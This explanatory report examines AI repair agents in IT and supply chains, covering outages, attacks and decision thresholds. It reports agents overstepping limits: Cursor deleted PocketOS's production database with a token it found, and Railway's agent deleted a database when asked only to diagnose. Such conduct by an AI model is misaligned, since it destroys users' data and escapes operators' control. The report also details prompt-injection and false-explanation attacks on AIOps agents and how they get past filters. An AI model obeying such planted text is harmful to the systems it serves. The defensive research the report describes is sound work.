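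ERP Today's *Agentic AI Operating Models are Redefining Supply Chain Design* cites an IBM survey of executives, made with the software company Oracle and the consultancy Accelalpha. In the survey, 62% of supply-chain leaders said they believe that agents built into their software speed up action, but 72% of respondents had concerns about the accuracy or bias of the data behind generative AI. These are opinions collected by companies that sell the technology, and the executives may not have measured either the speed of action or the quality of the data.

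*Agentic AI for Supply Chain Resilience* (Pogna, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examines what practitioners would let an agent do. Pogna interviewed three AI experts and three supply-chain experts, then ran two focus groups and further interviews, including one with an Airbus pilot, to compare supply chains with aviation. The participants are too few to represent the industry, but they had to name specific actions that an agent should always or never be allowed to take, which survey respondents are seldom asked to do.

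They were comfortable with agents that monitor the supply chain and warn of slow-moving risks. They wanted an agent responding to a disruption to gather information from disconnected systems and take limited actions, with a person validating every critical step. These uses fall mostly within three of the four levels of autonomy: reading, proposing, and acting after approval.

Pogna turned their views into a two-part test. The company must first establish that a proposed agent would make the supply chain more resilient. It then decides how much autonomy to give the agent, based on how well it can monitor the agent and undo its actions. The highest level the test allows is "bounded autonomy". Pogna also recommends trying agents on invented disruptions unlike any in the company's records, because an agent tested only on past events may fail on a new one.

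The comparison with aviation only partly supports this caution. Pogna notes that aircraft automation is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same action, and that regulators must certify it. A language model can order different amounts in identical games, and no regulator certifies a purchasing agent before a company connects it to its ERP system.

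## How can an automatic repair make a disruption worse?

An automatic repair makes a disruption worse when it does more harm than the fault would have done, and software can act before anyone has time to object. The best-documented cases are two outages on which GitHub and AWS published detailed reports, and both involved ordinary automation without a language model. The cases with AI agents are smaller and more recent, and the people involved disagree about important parts of them.

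### Acting on old or wrong information

GitHub hosts software projects. On 21 October 2018, technicians replacing faulty optical equipment cut the connection between GitHub's main data centre on the US East Coast and the nearby network hub. The connection came back after 43 seconds, but GitHub's service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) explains how an automatic repair prolonged the disruption.

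GitHub kept much of its data in clusters of databases. In each cluster, one database (the primary) accepted new data and the others held copies. A program called Orchestrator watched the clusters and appointed a new primary when one failed. During the 43 seconds, the copies of Orchestrator on the West Coast and in a public cloud lost contact with the main data centre. Together they formed a majority and began moving the primaries to the West Coast. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications immediately started sending new data there.

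The old primaries still held a few seconds of data that had never been copied to the West Coast. One of the busiest clusters had 954 uncopied entries. Each coast now had data that the other lacked, so engineers couldn't safely switch back. Staying on the West Coast databases was also a problem, because applications in the East used them so often that the cross-country delay made the service unusable for many people.

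GitHub chose to protect the data and accept a longer outage. It paused some functions and rebuilt the eastern databases, partly from backups of several terabytes, which took until 11:12 UTC the next day. It then had to work through a backlog of more than five million notifications to other companies' software. About 200,000 of them had expired while they waited, and GitHub's system dropped them before anyone noticed. GitHub says it lost no user data, but its staff had to reconcile some of the entries by hand.

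Orchestrator did what GitHub had configured it to do. Moving the primaries might have been right if the data centre had burned down, and a 43-second break looks the same as a long one until it ends. Waiting a minute would have avoided the incident, but it would also delay recovery from every real loss of a data centre by a minute.

A language model can also pick up wrong information from text. Amazon's retail site had several outages in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites another newspaper's count of four high-severity incidents in one week. Amazon said that in one of these outages, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

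Amazon says AI tools played no part in the other incidents and that AI-written code caused none of them. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss the outages.

Amazon doesn't say what the advice was, or whether the engineer was repairing something at the time. But the tool only proposed an action and a person carried it out, so this happened at a low level of autonomy. Approval catches such an error only if the person approving knows that the wiki is out of date. (Someone could also plant false information on purpose, which is a separate problem.)

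### Two controllers that undo each other's work

Information can go out of date during a repair. The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began this way, and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence in detail.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the directory that translates a name into the numeric addresses of servers. AWS updates DynamoDB's entries automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for where traffic should go, and three identical programs called Enactors apply the newest plan. AWS runs three in case one fails.

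That night, two Enactors got in each other's way. If we call them A and B, the events went like this:

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, which was true. It then ran into unusual delays and had to retry several updates.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans. Enactor B picked one up and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked only once, before the delays, so nothing stopped it.
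4. Enactor B finished with a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted A's plan, which was now in force, and every address for DynamoDB disappeared.

The deletion also left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply another plan, so the automation AWS had built to survive failures could not repair this one. The addresses disappeared at 11:48 PM Pacific time. Engineers had traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 AM and restored the entries by 2:25 AM.

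Each step looks reasonable by itself. Enactor A checked before acting, and B was supposed to remove old plans. The damage came from the delay between A's check and its action. Repair agents have the same delay, and it can be long. The agent that triages alarms at Kiro took more than 13 minutes to reach the diagnosis in Somarouthu's example. An agent that acted on that diagnosis would be using some facts that were more than 13 minutes old, or more than an hour old if an engineer took an hour to approve the action.

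Two agents could easily do this in a supply chain. In the late-shipment example, suppose a purchasing agent reads that the ship won't arrive until day 22 and books 1,800 parts by air. The official plan still shows the shipment arriving on day 10, because the planning software hasn't run since the email came in. A second agent, assigned to reduce surplus stock, reads the plan, finds 1,800 parts too many and cancels the air shipment. The purchasing agent finds its order cancelled and books another. Both agents would report that they had done their job, but if this happens once an hour and each cancellation costs $500, they would spend $12,000 in a day, more than the $10,800 for the air freight.

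### More load on an overloaded system

DynamoDB was working again in under three hours, but the full AWS outage lasted until 2:20 p.m. Much of the delay came from overloads that began while AWS's systems were catching up. When programs keep resending requests that timed out, an overload can become a metastable failure, which continues after its trigger is gone.

Clark and colleagues built a failure of this kind into SREGym. A hotel-booking application receives 3,000 requests a second. Its programs wait only 50 milliseconds for each other's answers and may then retry up to 30 times. When the researchers briefly stress the processors, answers take longer than 50 milliseconds and the retries begin.

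If each attempt fails with probability f, a request takes on average

1 + f + f² + … + f³⁰

attempts. For f below 1, this equals (1 − f³¹) / (1 − f). With 3,000 requests a second, the load grows as follows:

| Attempts that fail | Average attempts per request | Attempts per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 6,000 |
| 90% | 9.6 | about 28,900 |
| 100% | 31 | 93,000 |

The last row counts a first attempt and 30 retries for every request. The 93,000 is a maximum calculated from the settings, not a measurement. If programs retry immediately, the load reaches that maximum in about 1.55 seconds, because each of the 31 attempts takes 50 milliseconds. A pause before each retry would slow the buildup, but the load would reach the same maximum if every attempt kept failing and nobody gave up.

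Now suppose the application has ten servers that can each handle 1,000 attempts a second (this capacity is invented). They normally receive 3,000 attempts a second in total, or 30% of their capacity. Once every attempt fails, retries raise the load to 93,000 attempts a second, far above the capacity of 10,000. The servers work at full speed, but mostly on attempts whose senders have already stopped waiting and will retry. The failure will therefore continue even if the processors recover completely. If the limit were two retries instead of 30, the load could never exceed 9,000 attempts a second and the application would recover by itself.

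### Why a restart may not help

An agent that inspects one of these servers finds a long queue and slow answers, and a restart is a standard response to both. Suppose the agent restarts the ten servers one at a time, taking a minute for each. While one server is down, each of the other nine receives about 10,300 attempts a second instead of 9,300.

The restarted server comes back with an empty queue, but it again receives 9,300 attempts a second and can handle only 1,000. The surplus builds a queue of 50 attempts in about six milliseconds, enough to make every new attempt wait 50 milliseconds and time out. The restart has cut the application's capacity by a tenth for a minute and gained almost nothing. If it also emptied the server's cache, the server is now slower than before. Ten restarts in a row would keep the application short of capacity for ten minutes.

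Adding servers would help eventually, but the application would need at least 93 to handle traffic that three could handle on a normal day. Turning requests away is cheaper. If the application accepted only 320 new requests a second, those would cause at most 9,920 attempts a second. The servers could catch up, the retries would stop, and the application could then accept all requests again.

That means deliberately rejecting almost 90% of requests, which an agent is unlikely to suggest if it has mistaken the retries for real demand. Claude made a similar mistake with Palcuie's lost cache.

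AWS got into a similar state after it repaired DynamoDB's DNS entries. In its EC2 service, which rents out virtual servers, the software that manages the physical machines keeps a lease on each one and has to check the machine every few minutes to maintain the lease. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases expired throughout the first outage. When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 AM, the software tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that the work timed out before it was complete and the software queued it again, a state AWS calls congestive collapse.

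AWS had no established procedure for it. After several other attempts, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 AM and restarted selected machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 AM the software had renewed every lease, about three hours after the original fault ended.

Restarts helped at AWS after engineers had limited the incoming work, and they sometimes helped in SREGym after agents had corrected the bad setting. The calculation suggests that restarts alone would have failed in a retry storm, although neither case tested this directly.

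Later that morning, AWS's automation began to remove working capacity. New virtual servers were coming online before they had received their network settings. AWS's load balancers, which spread requests across servers, regularly test each server and withdraw any that fail. Servers failed one test and passed the next, so the load balancers kept removing and restoring them, in some cases when nothing was wrong with them. These changes put more load on the testing system, which delayed its results. The delays triggered an automatic failover that took capacity in entire zones (separate groups of data centres) out of service.

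Automatic failover can make an application fail even when it has plenty of spare capacity. If an application runs in three zones and uses half its capacity in each, withdrawing one zone leaves the other two running at 75%. If the automation withdraws two, the last one needs 150% of its capacity, and the application fails. Engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36 AM, which brought the healthy servers back and ended the connection errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered.

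GitHub has also found that failovers work badly under heavy load. In several outages in 2026, switching to another database at peak times rarely brought quick relief, and engineers often had to reduce traffic manually, according to a review of GitHub's reports by The Stack, a trade publication.

### Many agents that make the same move

A repair that works well for one system can fail when many systems need it at once. This happened to Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large amounts of data, during the October outage. When the credentials on a Redshift machine expire, automation replaces the machine with a new one from EC2. That night, credentials expired on many clusters while EC2 couldn't reliably provide new machines. The replacements got stuck halfway, and customers couldn't query their data while they waited.

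At 6:45 AM, engineers stopped the queue of replacements from growing, but they didn't free all the affected clusters until 4:05 AM the next day, almost 14 hours after the rest of the outage had ended. Redshift's replacements had turned an existing shortage of machines into an outage for customers whose clusters got stuck.

In a supply chain, identical orders can make a shortage look much larger than it is. Suppose ten companies each need 100 units of a part every week, and their only supplier can make just 800 instead of the usual 1,000. The supplier divides the 800 units in proportion to the orders, and unfilled orders lapse at the end of the week. Each company receives 80% of its order, so its purchasing agent orders 125 units the next week, because 80% of 125 is 100.

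| Week | Order per company | Total orders | Share supplied | Parts per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 80% | 80 |
| 2 | 125 | 1,250 | 64% | 80 |
| 3 | 156 | 1,563 | 51% | 80 |
| 11 | 931 | 9,313 | 9% | 80 |

Orders rise by 25% a week, but no company receives any extra parts. By week 11, the supplier receives orders for more than nine times the real demand. If it then expands its capacity to match, or finds old stock and fills every order, each company receives more than nine weeks' supply at once. The bullwhip effect would then carry the error further up the chain. The retry storm works in much the same way, with requests instead of purchase orders.

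A larger order does help a company if no other company places one. If one agent orders 125 parts and the other nine order 100 each, it gets about 98 and each of the others gets 78. A company that tests a purchasing agent before its competitors have one could therefore find that the agent handles shortages very well, but the test would not show what happens when all ten companies use it.

Unlike the GitHub and AWS cases, this example is a calculation, and it shows only that the mechanism is possible. The result also depends on how the supplier divides the parts, since a larger order would gain nothing if the supplier divided them according to last year's purchases. Human purchasers also inflate their orders in a shortage, but agents could do it faster and at the same moment, especially if several companies' agents use the same model and receive the same delay notice. Long and colleagues found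 that agents in the beer game sometimes overreacted to unfilled orders in much the same way.

### A deletion to clear a small obstacle

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for bookings and customer records. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Incident Database, this happened on 24 April, while the agent was working on a task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for tests.

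Most of the details come from a post on X by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. According to The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'*, which draws on that post, the agent encountered a credential mismatch. It found an access token stored elsewhere and used it to send a command that deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds.

Railway, which hosted the database, confirms the central facts. Its employee Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume (a virtual disk). Because the token was valid, Railway's system carried out the command as it would for any other program. The backups were also lost because, according to Crane, Railway stored them on the same volume.

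Tom's Hardware reports that Railway's customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard, while a deletion sent directly to its programming interface took effect at once. (Railway has since changed this.) A person using the dashboard would have had time to notice the mistake and reverse it, but the agent used the programming interface, which had no undo option.

Accounts of the damage differ. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* gives Crane's figure of more than 30 hours of disruption, and The Indian Express reports significant gaps in the data after PocketOS restored a partial backup. But in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane and Railway's chief executive agree that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men making contact. Abdelwahab says PocketOS has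 all its data back. The reported gaps probably date from before this recovery. The two times can both be right, since the 30 hours are measured from the deletion and the 30 minutes from the contact.

Crane and others also disagree about the cause. Crane blames the design of AI tools and of the infrastructure they use, while IBTimes UK notes that others would not rule out user error. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. This explanation is weak evidence because a language model writes such explanations after the event and may give a plausible story instead of the actual cause.

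The agent treated a small obstacle as a fault and tried to repair it, as repair agents do, although Cursor is not a dedicated repair agent and PocketOS had no outage until the agent caused one. If the agent had stopped, a test task would have waited until a developer fixed the credentials.

*Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, describes something closer to a failed repair. The customer johanstivenrengifo reports asking Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. By this account, the agent deleted the database and the disk with its data, then set up new, empty ones. The disk held about 400 megabytes of backups of a production database. The thread's status later changed to "solved", with no public explanation.

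The customer had asked only for a diagnosis. This account comes from one unverified post, but the mistake it describes is plausible. A new, empty database may well accept connections, so the repair would pass a test that checked only for the connection error.

### The disputed outage at AWS

In December 2025, AWS had an interruption that press reports link to Kiro, its AI coding tool. (This is the tool that developers use, not the read-only agent that triages the service's alarms.) The story comes from the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, which relies mainly on unnamed employees and other people familiar with the matter. Amazon published a reply a day later. The two accounts differ on several points:

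| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error: someone had misconfigured a role, which gave too much access |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| What it affected | A system that customers use to explore their costs | AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions; no customer inquiries |
| Another incident | An earlier outage involved Amazon Q Developer, an older AI tool | No second event affected AWS |

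The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon told the newspaper it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", so it accepts that they were. It also said that the other incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", so it seems to dispute the incident's importance more than its existence. The length of the outage is harder to establish. Amazon wrote an internal report on the outage, according to The Decoder, but outsiders have only these competing statements, whereas GitHub published a timeline to the minute.

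Both sides may be right about the cause. The misconfigured role explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did so. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The role did allow that, but an engineer with the same access might not have considered deletion a sensible way to solve the problem. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but the newspaper's report gives no figures from either side. A fair comparison would require knowing how many changes people and agents each made with similar permissions, and how many of those went wrong.

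Kiro was a coding agent too, but one senior AWS employee said that in the two incidents the engineers "let the AI [agent] resolve an issue without intervention", which comes close to describing automatic remediation. Employees also said that the engineers involved had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks for permission by default, but that the engineer's role was broader than expected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems but, as The Stack points out, did not specify whether this includes access by an agent.

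## Can an attacker steer a repair agent through the data it reads?

An attacker can steer a repair agent through the data it reads, at least in tests. In the main study of this risk, an attack that needed no password or inside knowledge led repair agents to choose a harmful repair in 90% of trials. Filters for suspicious text caught few or none of these attacks. Limiting what the agent can do gives better protection, but a deceived agent can still pick the wrong action from those it is allowed to take.

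### Commands and false facts

Outsiders write much of what a repair agent reads. If someone types a nonexistent username into a login page, the application usually logs the failed attempt, including the username. Web addresses and browser names get into logs in the same way. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) points out that anyone whose input causes an error can put text in front of an agent. In a supply chain, outsiders write even more of the data, since supplier emails and invoices come from other companies. The agent that reads this text can often restart servers or order parts, which the people who wrote it can't do themselves.

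An attacker can steer an agent in two ways by planting text in the data it reads. The text can contain instructions, such as to ignore the agent's task or mark an attack as harmless. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The text can also contain false information, which leads the agent to cause harm while carrying out its assigned task.

In the late-shipment example, someone could forge the supplier's email about the delay, and the agent would book air freight that nobody needs. A rule against following instructions in emails wouldn't prevent this, because the email contains no instructions.

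### Errors with a false explanation

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested this kind of deception on two IT agents, each running on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. They used three demonstration applications from AIOpsLab: a social network, a web shop and a hotel-booking site. An attack program sent faulty requests, which the application logged as errors along with some of the attacker's text. That text gave a plausible but false reason for the errors and recommended a remedy. The errors also set off the alarm that started the agent.

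The remedies were to install software from a source the attacker controls, return to a version with a known security hole, or weaken a security setting. The researchers ran every combination of agent, model, application and remedy five times, for 180 trials. The attack succeeded in 96% of trials with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. A trial counted as a success if the agent's repair matched the attacker's, so these percentages measure how often agents made harmful choices rather than how often break-ins occurred. A language model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked.

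Ordinary injected commands failed completely. The researchers took the easiest target and replaced the false explanation with ten standard phrases, such as a demand to ignore earlier instructions. None of them worked, and in about 54% of these runs the agent recognised the text as malicious. These models apparently distrusted commands much more than explanations. Schneier (2025), in *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*, accordingly classes the study's method as an "input integrity attack". (It isn't a pure case of a false fact, because the text also recommended a remedy.)

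The agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing. They often looked up true details, such as the exact version of the web server, and added them to their reports. An engineer asked to approve the repair would see a report that is partly correct. Pasquini and colleagues expect this to help the attack get past human reviewers, but they did not test it with human reviewers.

The success rates may overstate how often the attack would work in a real outage. The applications had no faults of their own, so the agent had few other explanations to consider besides the planted one, and both models are now old. But the rates may also understate the risk, because the attack did not adapt to the agent's actions and a real attacker could keep trying.

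### Newer models

Shah's April 2026 tests include some newer models. He planted commands in cloud logs and error reports, many of them disguised as a company's own repair procedures. Eight models then investigated, using tools for running commands, while the test software intercepted every dangerous command. Each model had 160 trials with planted commands and 50 with harmless data. The table shows five of the eight models.

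| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command on harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but it issued a dangerous command of its own in 19.4% of trials with planted text and in none with harmless data, so the planted text apparently still influenced it. Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often with harmless data as with planted text. These figures are rough because Shah's software used simple text patterns to decide which commands were dangerous.

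The disguise made a large difference. In five trials each, GPT-4o never obeyed one openly suspicious text but always obeyed another that cited an invented company procedure.

Telling the agents to investigate without carrying out fixes reduced how often they issued the planted command to below 2% of trials for seven of the eight models, though Llama still issued it in 30%. That instruction is useful for an agent that only diagnoses problems, but a repair agent has to carry out fixes.

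### Removing outsiders' text

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes outsiders' text before the agent sees it. Before the agent goes into service, a program sends requests containing a unique marker to every part of the application it can find. It then searches the telemetry for the marker to find the fields that an outsider can write to. From then on, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused forty errors. Engineers can still read the original text.

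None of the repeated attacks succeeded with this defence in place. The defence also made little difference to ordinary work, as the agent completed 18 of 36 runs without it and 17 with it. But those runs covered only two faults, a wrong port number and a missing database user, and neither depends on what users write. In Palcuie's New Year's Eve incident, Claude recognised fraud partly because the accounts shared an email template, which neutral labels would probably have hidden.

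The defence fails if the search misses a field, and it protects only the telemetry. Shah describes how an attacker put a destructive instruction into an extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding tool, where a filter on telemetry would not have caught it. The defence would also be little use for supplier emails, because if software replaces the new delivery date with a label, the agent can't act on a real delay either.

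### A flaw in ServiceNow's agents

An attacker who can impersonate an employee may be able to give an agent orders directly, without planting text in the data it reads. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT tickets and other internal requests. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported a flaw in ServiceNow's AI agent products. An attacker with no credentials needed only an employee's email address to impersonate that employee and run agents under their identity (Knowles, 2026, *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*). If the employee was an administrator, the agents acted with an administrator's rights.

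According to The Hacker News (2026), ServiceNow fixed most of its hosted systems on 30 October 2025 and gave patches to partners and to customers who run the software themselves. ServiceNow disclosed the flaw on 12 January 2026 and advised customers to update if they hadn't already. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. AppOmni, which discovered the flaw, calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far.

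This was a failure to check identity, not a prompt injection. The agent would have received an ordinary request that seemed to come from someone entitled to make it, so a filter for suspicious text would not have caught it. The damage would have depended on what the agents could do for the person being impersonated.

### A security agent with a fixed list of actions

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) combines a filter with a fixed list of actions. The agent responds to security alerts and can ask to block a network address, stop a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or run a prewritten script. The model supplies an action and a target but never writes the command. Separate software checks that the target has the right form and inserts it into a ready-made command.

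The filter is an extra language-model call that classifies a log entry as either merely describing an attack or containing instructions from the attacker. The researchers tested it on 200 adversarial texts and 1,000 ordinary log lines. The model recognised 50 of the adversarial texts (25.0%) without the filter. Adding the filter raised the number caught to 189 (94.5%), but the system also wrongly blocked one ordinary line (0.1%). One false alarm is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely.

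The 11 misses matter because an attacker can try again. If each text had an independent 5.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of n texts does would be

1 − 0.945ⁿ

The chance that at least one text gets past the filter exceeds 50% at the thirteenth text. An attacker might need fewer, because 10 of the filter's 11 misses came from a single collection of 50 texts, a miss rate of 20%. The filter also gives nearly the same verdict each time it checks the same text, so a text that gets through once will probably get through again.

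The 94.5% also covers only one kind of attack. Most of the 200 texts were requests meant to make chatbots produce harmful material, which the researchers took from public collections and disguised as log entries. None was a false explanation of an outage like those in Pasquini and colleagues' study. A filter that looks for instructions could easily miss such an explanation.

Koutidis and colleagues say the loop should stay supervised or delayed because it is slow. A text that passes the filter goes through three model calls in a row, which raised the median time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on their computer. That is acceptable when a person will review the action anyway, but too slow for tasks such as checking logins while users wait. Putting a smaller model in front cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58.0%.

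A live test gave another reason for supervision. The system received 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, and the agent proposed 41 actions. The system held all of them for approval and carried out none. In 36 cases the agent correctly chose to block the attacker's address. In one case it proposed stopping a process but named the wrong target, and the software check would have rejected that action.

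The other four actions came from an attack through a valid user account. The agent never proposed disabling the account, only blocking the attacker's address. The researchers count this as contained because blocking an address is on the list. But the attacker could have kept using the account from another address, so a person would still have had to notice that the repair was incomplete.

### Filtering the input or limiting the action

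How well a filter works depends mostly on what the attacker writes. The table puts the results from the three studies side by side.

| Filter | Planted text | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Prompt Shields | False explanations of errors | 0% |
| Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 | False explanations of errors | 0% |
| DataSentinel | False explanations of errors | 15% |
| Microsoft's Prompt Shields | Commands in cloud logs | 1 of 32 |
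| Google's Model Armor | Commands in cloud logs | 0 of 32 |
| NeMo Guardrails | Harmful requests in log entries | 94.5% |

The filters Shah tested did recognise the planted commands when he presented them without the surrounding log format. He reported the problem to Google, which replied that its reward programme doesn't cover ways around such filters.

Limits on the agent's actions work whether or not anyone detects the deception. An agent with read-only access can't install software from an attacker's source, even if it concludes that doing so would fix the problem. Shah argues that most of his attacks would have failed against a software check that lets the agent read freely, sends changes to a person for approval, and blocks changes to access rights. Such limits still seem to be uncommon in research systems. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues,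 2026) reviews 100 papers and concludes that the field has built agents that can act but has not yet bounded their authority.

An agent can still make the wrong choice within the limits set for it. In Pasquini and colleagues' study, the most successful harmful remedy, at 93%, was reverting to an older, vulnerable version. That looks like a rollback, which most repair agents need to be able to do. Similarly, checking that a network address is correctly formatted doesn't show whose it is, so an attacker might get the agent to block a company's payment provider.

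An attacker may also want the agent to do nothing, and a list of permitted actions can't prevent that. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) gave GPT-4o mini log entries from simulated attacks. When the entries included text falsely attributed to security staff, the model labelled 68% of them harmless. Warning the model that log fields are untrusted data cut this share to 15%. With the same warning and answers restricted to a few fixed labels, the share was 33%. The restriction kept the answers in the right format, but "harmless" was still one of the allowed labels.

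To guard against false facts, the agent needs evidence from sources the attacker can't write to. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes separating the parts of a log that the cloud provider generates from those its clients supply, and using only the provider's parts to link events. Its prototype implements little of the scheme beyond this. For the forged delay notice, the equivalent would be to check the carrier's tracking feed, or call the supplier on a number already in the ERP system, before booking the flight.

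## When should an agent act, wait or call a person?

An agent should act alone when its repair is likely enough to work, given the cost of a failed repair and the cost of having a person handle the incident. The calculation is simple once someone has estimated these costs, but the probability of success is much harder to estimate because agents usually overestimate it. The evidence comes from experiments in IT, security and general decision-making, and none of it comes from purchasing.

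### A threshold for acting alone

Let A be the total cost of an incident if the agent acts and its repair works, F the cost if it acts and the repair fails, and H the cost if a person handles the incident instead. A is normally lower than H, and H is lower than F. If the repair works with probability p, acting costs pA + (1 − p)F on average. The agent should act when that is less than H, which means when

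p > (F − H) / (F − A)

Suppose, for illustration, that A is 2, H is 30 and F is 200, in hundreds of dollars. The threshold is then 170/198, or 86%. If the company can quickly undo a failed repair, F might fall to 40, which would lower the threshold to 10/38, or 26%, even though the agent is no better at repairs.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, study the case where a correct action costs nothing. They prove that if the agent's probabilities are right, 1 − H/F is the only threshold that minimises the average cost. With the numbers above, this threshold is 85%. They also prove that a constant bias in the agent's estimates raises the cost, and a larger bias raises it more.

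Making repairs cheap to undo protects a company against an agent's overconfidence as well as against bad luck. For example, an agent might estimate a 90% chance of success when the real chance is 60%. It would act, at an average cost of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 200 = 81.2, when calling a person would have cost 30. If undoing the repair limits the cost of a failure to 40, acting costs only 17.2 on average, so the agent is right to act even though its estimate is wrong.

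In SREGym, Clark and colleagues found that current agents mitigated the problem in 68% to 89% of runs after a correct diagnosis and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one. Only the best of these rates meet the 86% threshold for acting alone, but nearly all meet the 26% threshold. The comparison is rough because p is the chance that a single repair works, and an agent could try several repairs in one run.

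The rule also assumes that a person always succeeds. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops this assumption in a model where a junior agent can hand its task to a senior one. The junior should escalate when its chance of success falls below

q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

Here q is the senior's chance of success, γ is the cost of escalating, L is the cost of an error, and (T − t)κ is the cost of the steps the junior still has to take. The same reasoning works for a person. With γ = 30, L = 200 and no steps left, a perfect helper gives the familiar 85%. A helper who succeeds 95% of the time lowers the threshold to 80%, so the agent should act slightly more often. (How well people really handle escalations is a question about supervision.)

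Finally, the rule compares averages, so a 1% chance of losing 20,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 200, even though losing 20,000 might put the company out of business.

### When another query is worth the delay

An agent can often gather more evidence before it decides. Suppose its diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right, and the repair works only if the diagnosis is right. With the first set of costs, acting at once would cost 61.4 on average and calling a person would cost 30, so the agent should call a person.

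Now suppose the agent can first run a query, like the check on the cache's hit rate, that comes back positive 90% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. The chance of a positive result is 64.5%. After a positive result, the diagnosis would be 98% likely to be right, and acting would cost about 6.6 on average. After a negative result, the agent would call a person, at a cost of 30. The average cost is 0.645 × 6.6 + 0.355 × 30, or about 14.9, which is about half the cost of calling a person straight away.

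The query is therefore worth running if it costs less than about 15. If the outage costs 2 per minute, the agent can spend up to about seven and a half minutes on the query. In the late-shipment example, calling the carrier before booking a flight was such a query.

An agent can also search for too long. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that lacks a piece of information and has finished all the work it can do without that information. In the best policy, two limits on the number of failed searches determine whether the agent searches again or asks a person. The right choice also depends on whether the person is free and what other agents need from them.

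H therefore changes during the day. If the only engineer on call is already dealing with two incidents, a third might have to wait an hour, and H could rise from 30 to 100. The threshold then falls from 86% to 51%.

### Separate limits for three kinds of risk

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, developed a fuller version of such a rule for IT repairs. Their agent has four kinds of choice: execute a repair, escalate to a person, wait for more evidence, or deliberately do nothing. It learns from past incidents to solve a constrained decision problem:

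maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] while keeping E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

The state s describes the incident at step t, a is the agent's choice, and γ gives later steps less weight. The reward r is +1 if the action resolves the incident, 0 for a partial repair or an escalation, and negative if the action fails or makes things worse. The variable c counts false remediations, and ε is the operator's limit on them.

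A limit on the total doesn't prevent a single disastrous action, so the agent also checks every possible repair against three separate limits:

- Blast radius is roughly the share of services that the action would disturb. The researchers estimate it from the map of which services depend on which.
- Irreversibility is 1 minus the predicted chance of undoing the action in time.
- Uncertainty is the disagreement among five models that each predict the action's outcome. They tend to disagree when an incident is unlike any in the records.

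The agent rejects a repair that exceeds any of these limits, however likely it is to work. It then picks the best remaining repair and carries it out only if doing so looks better than escalating.

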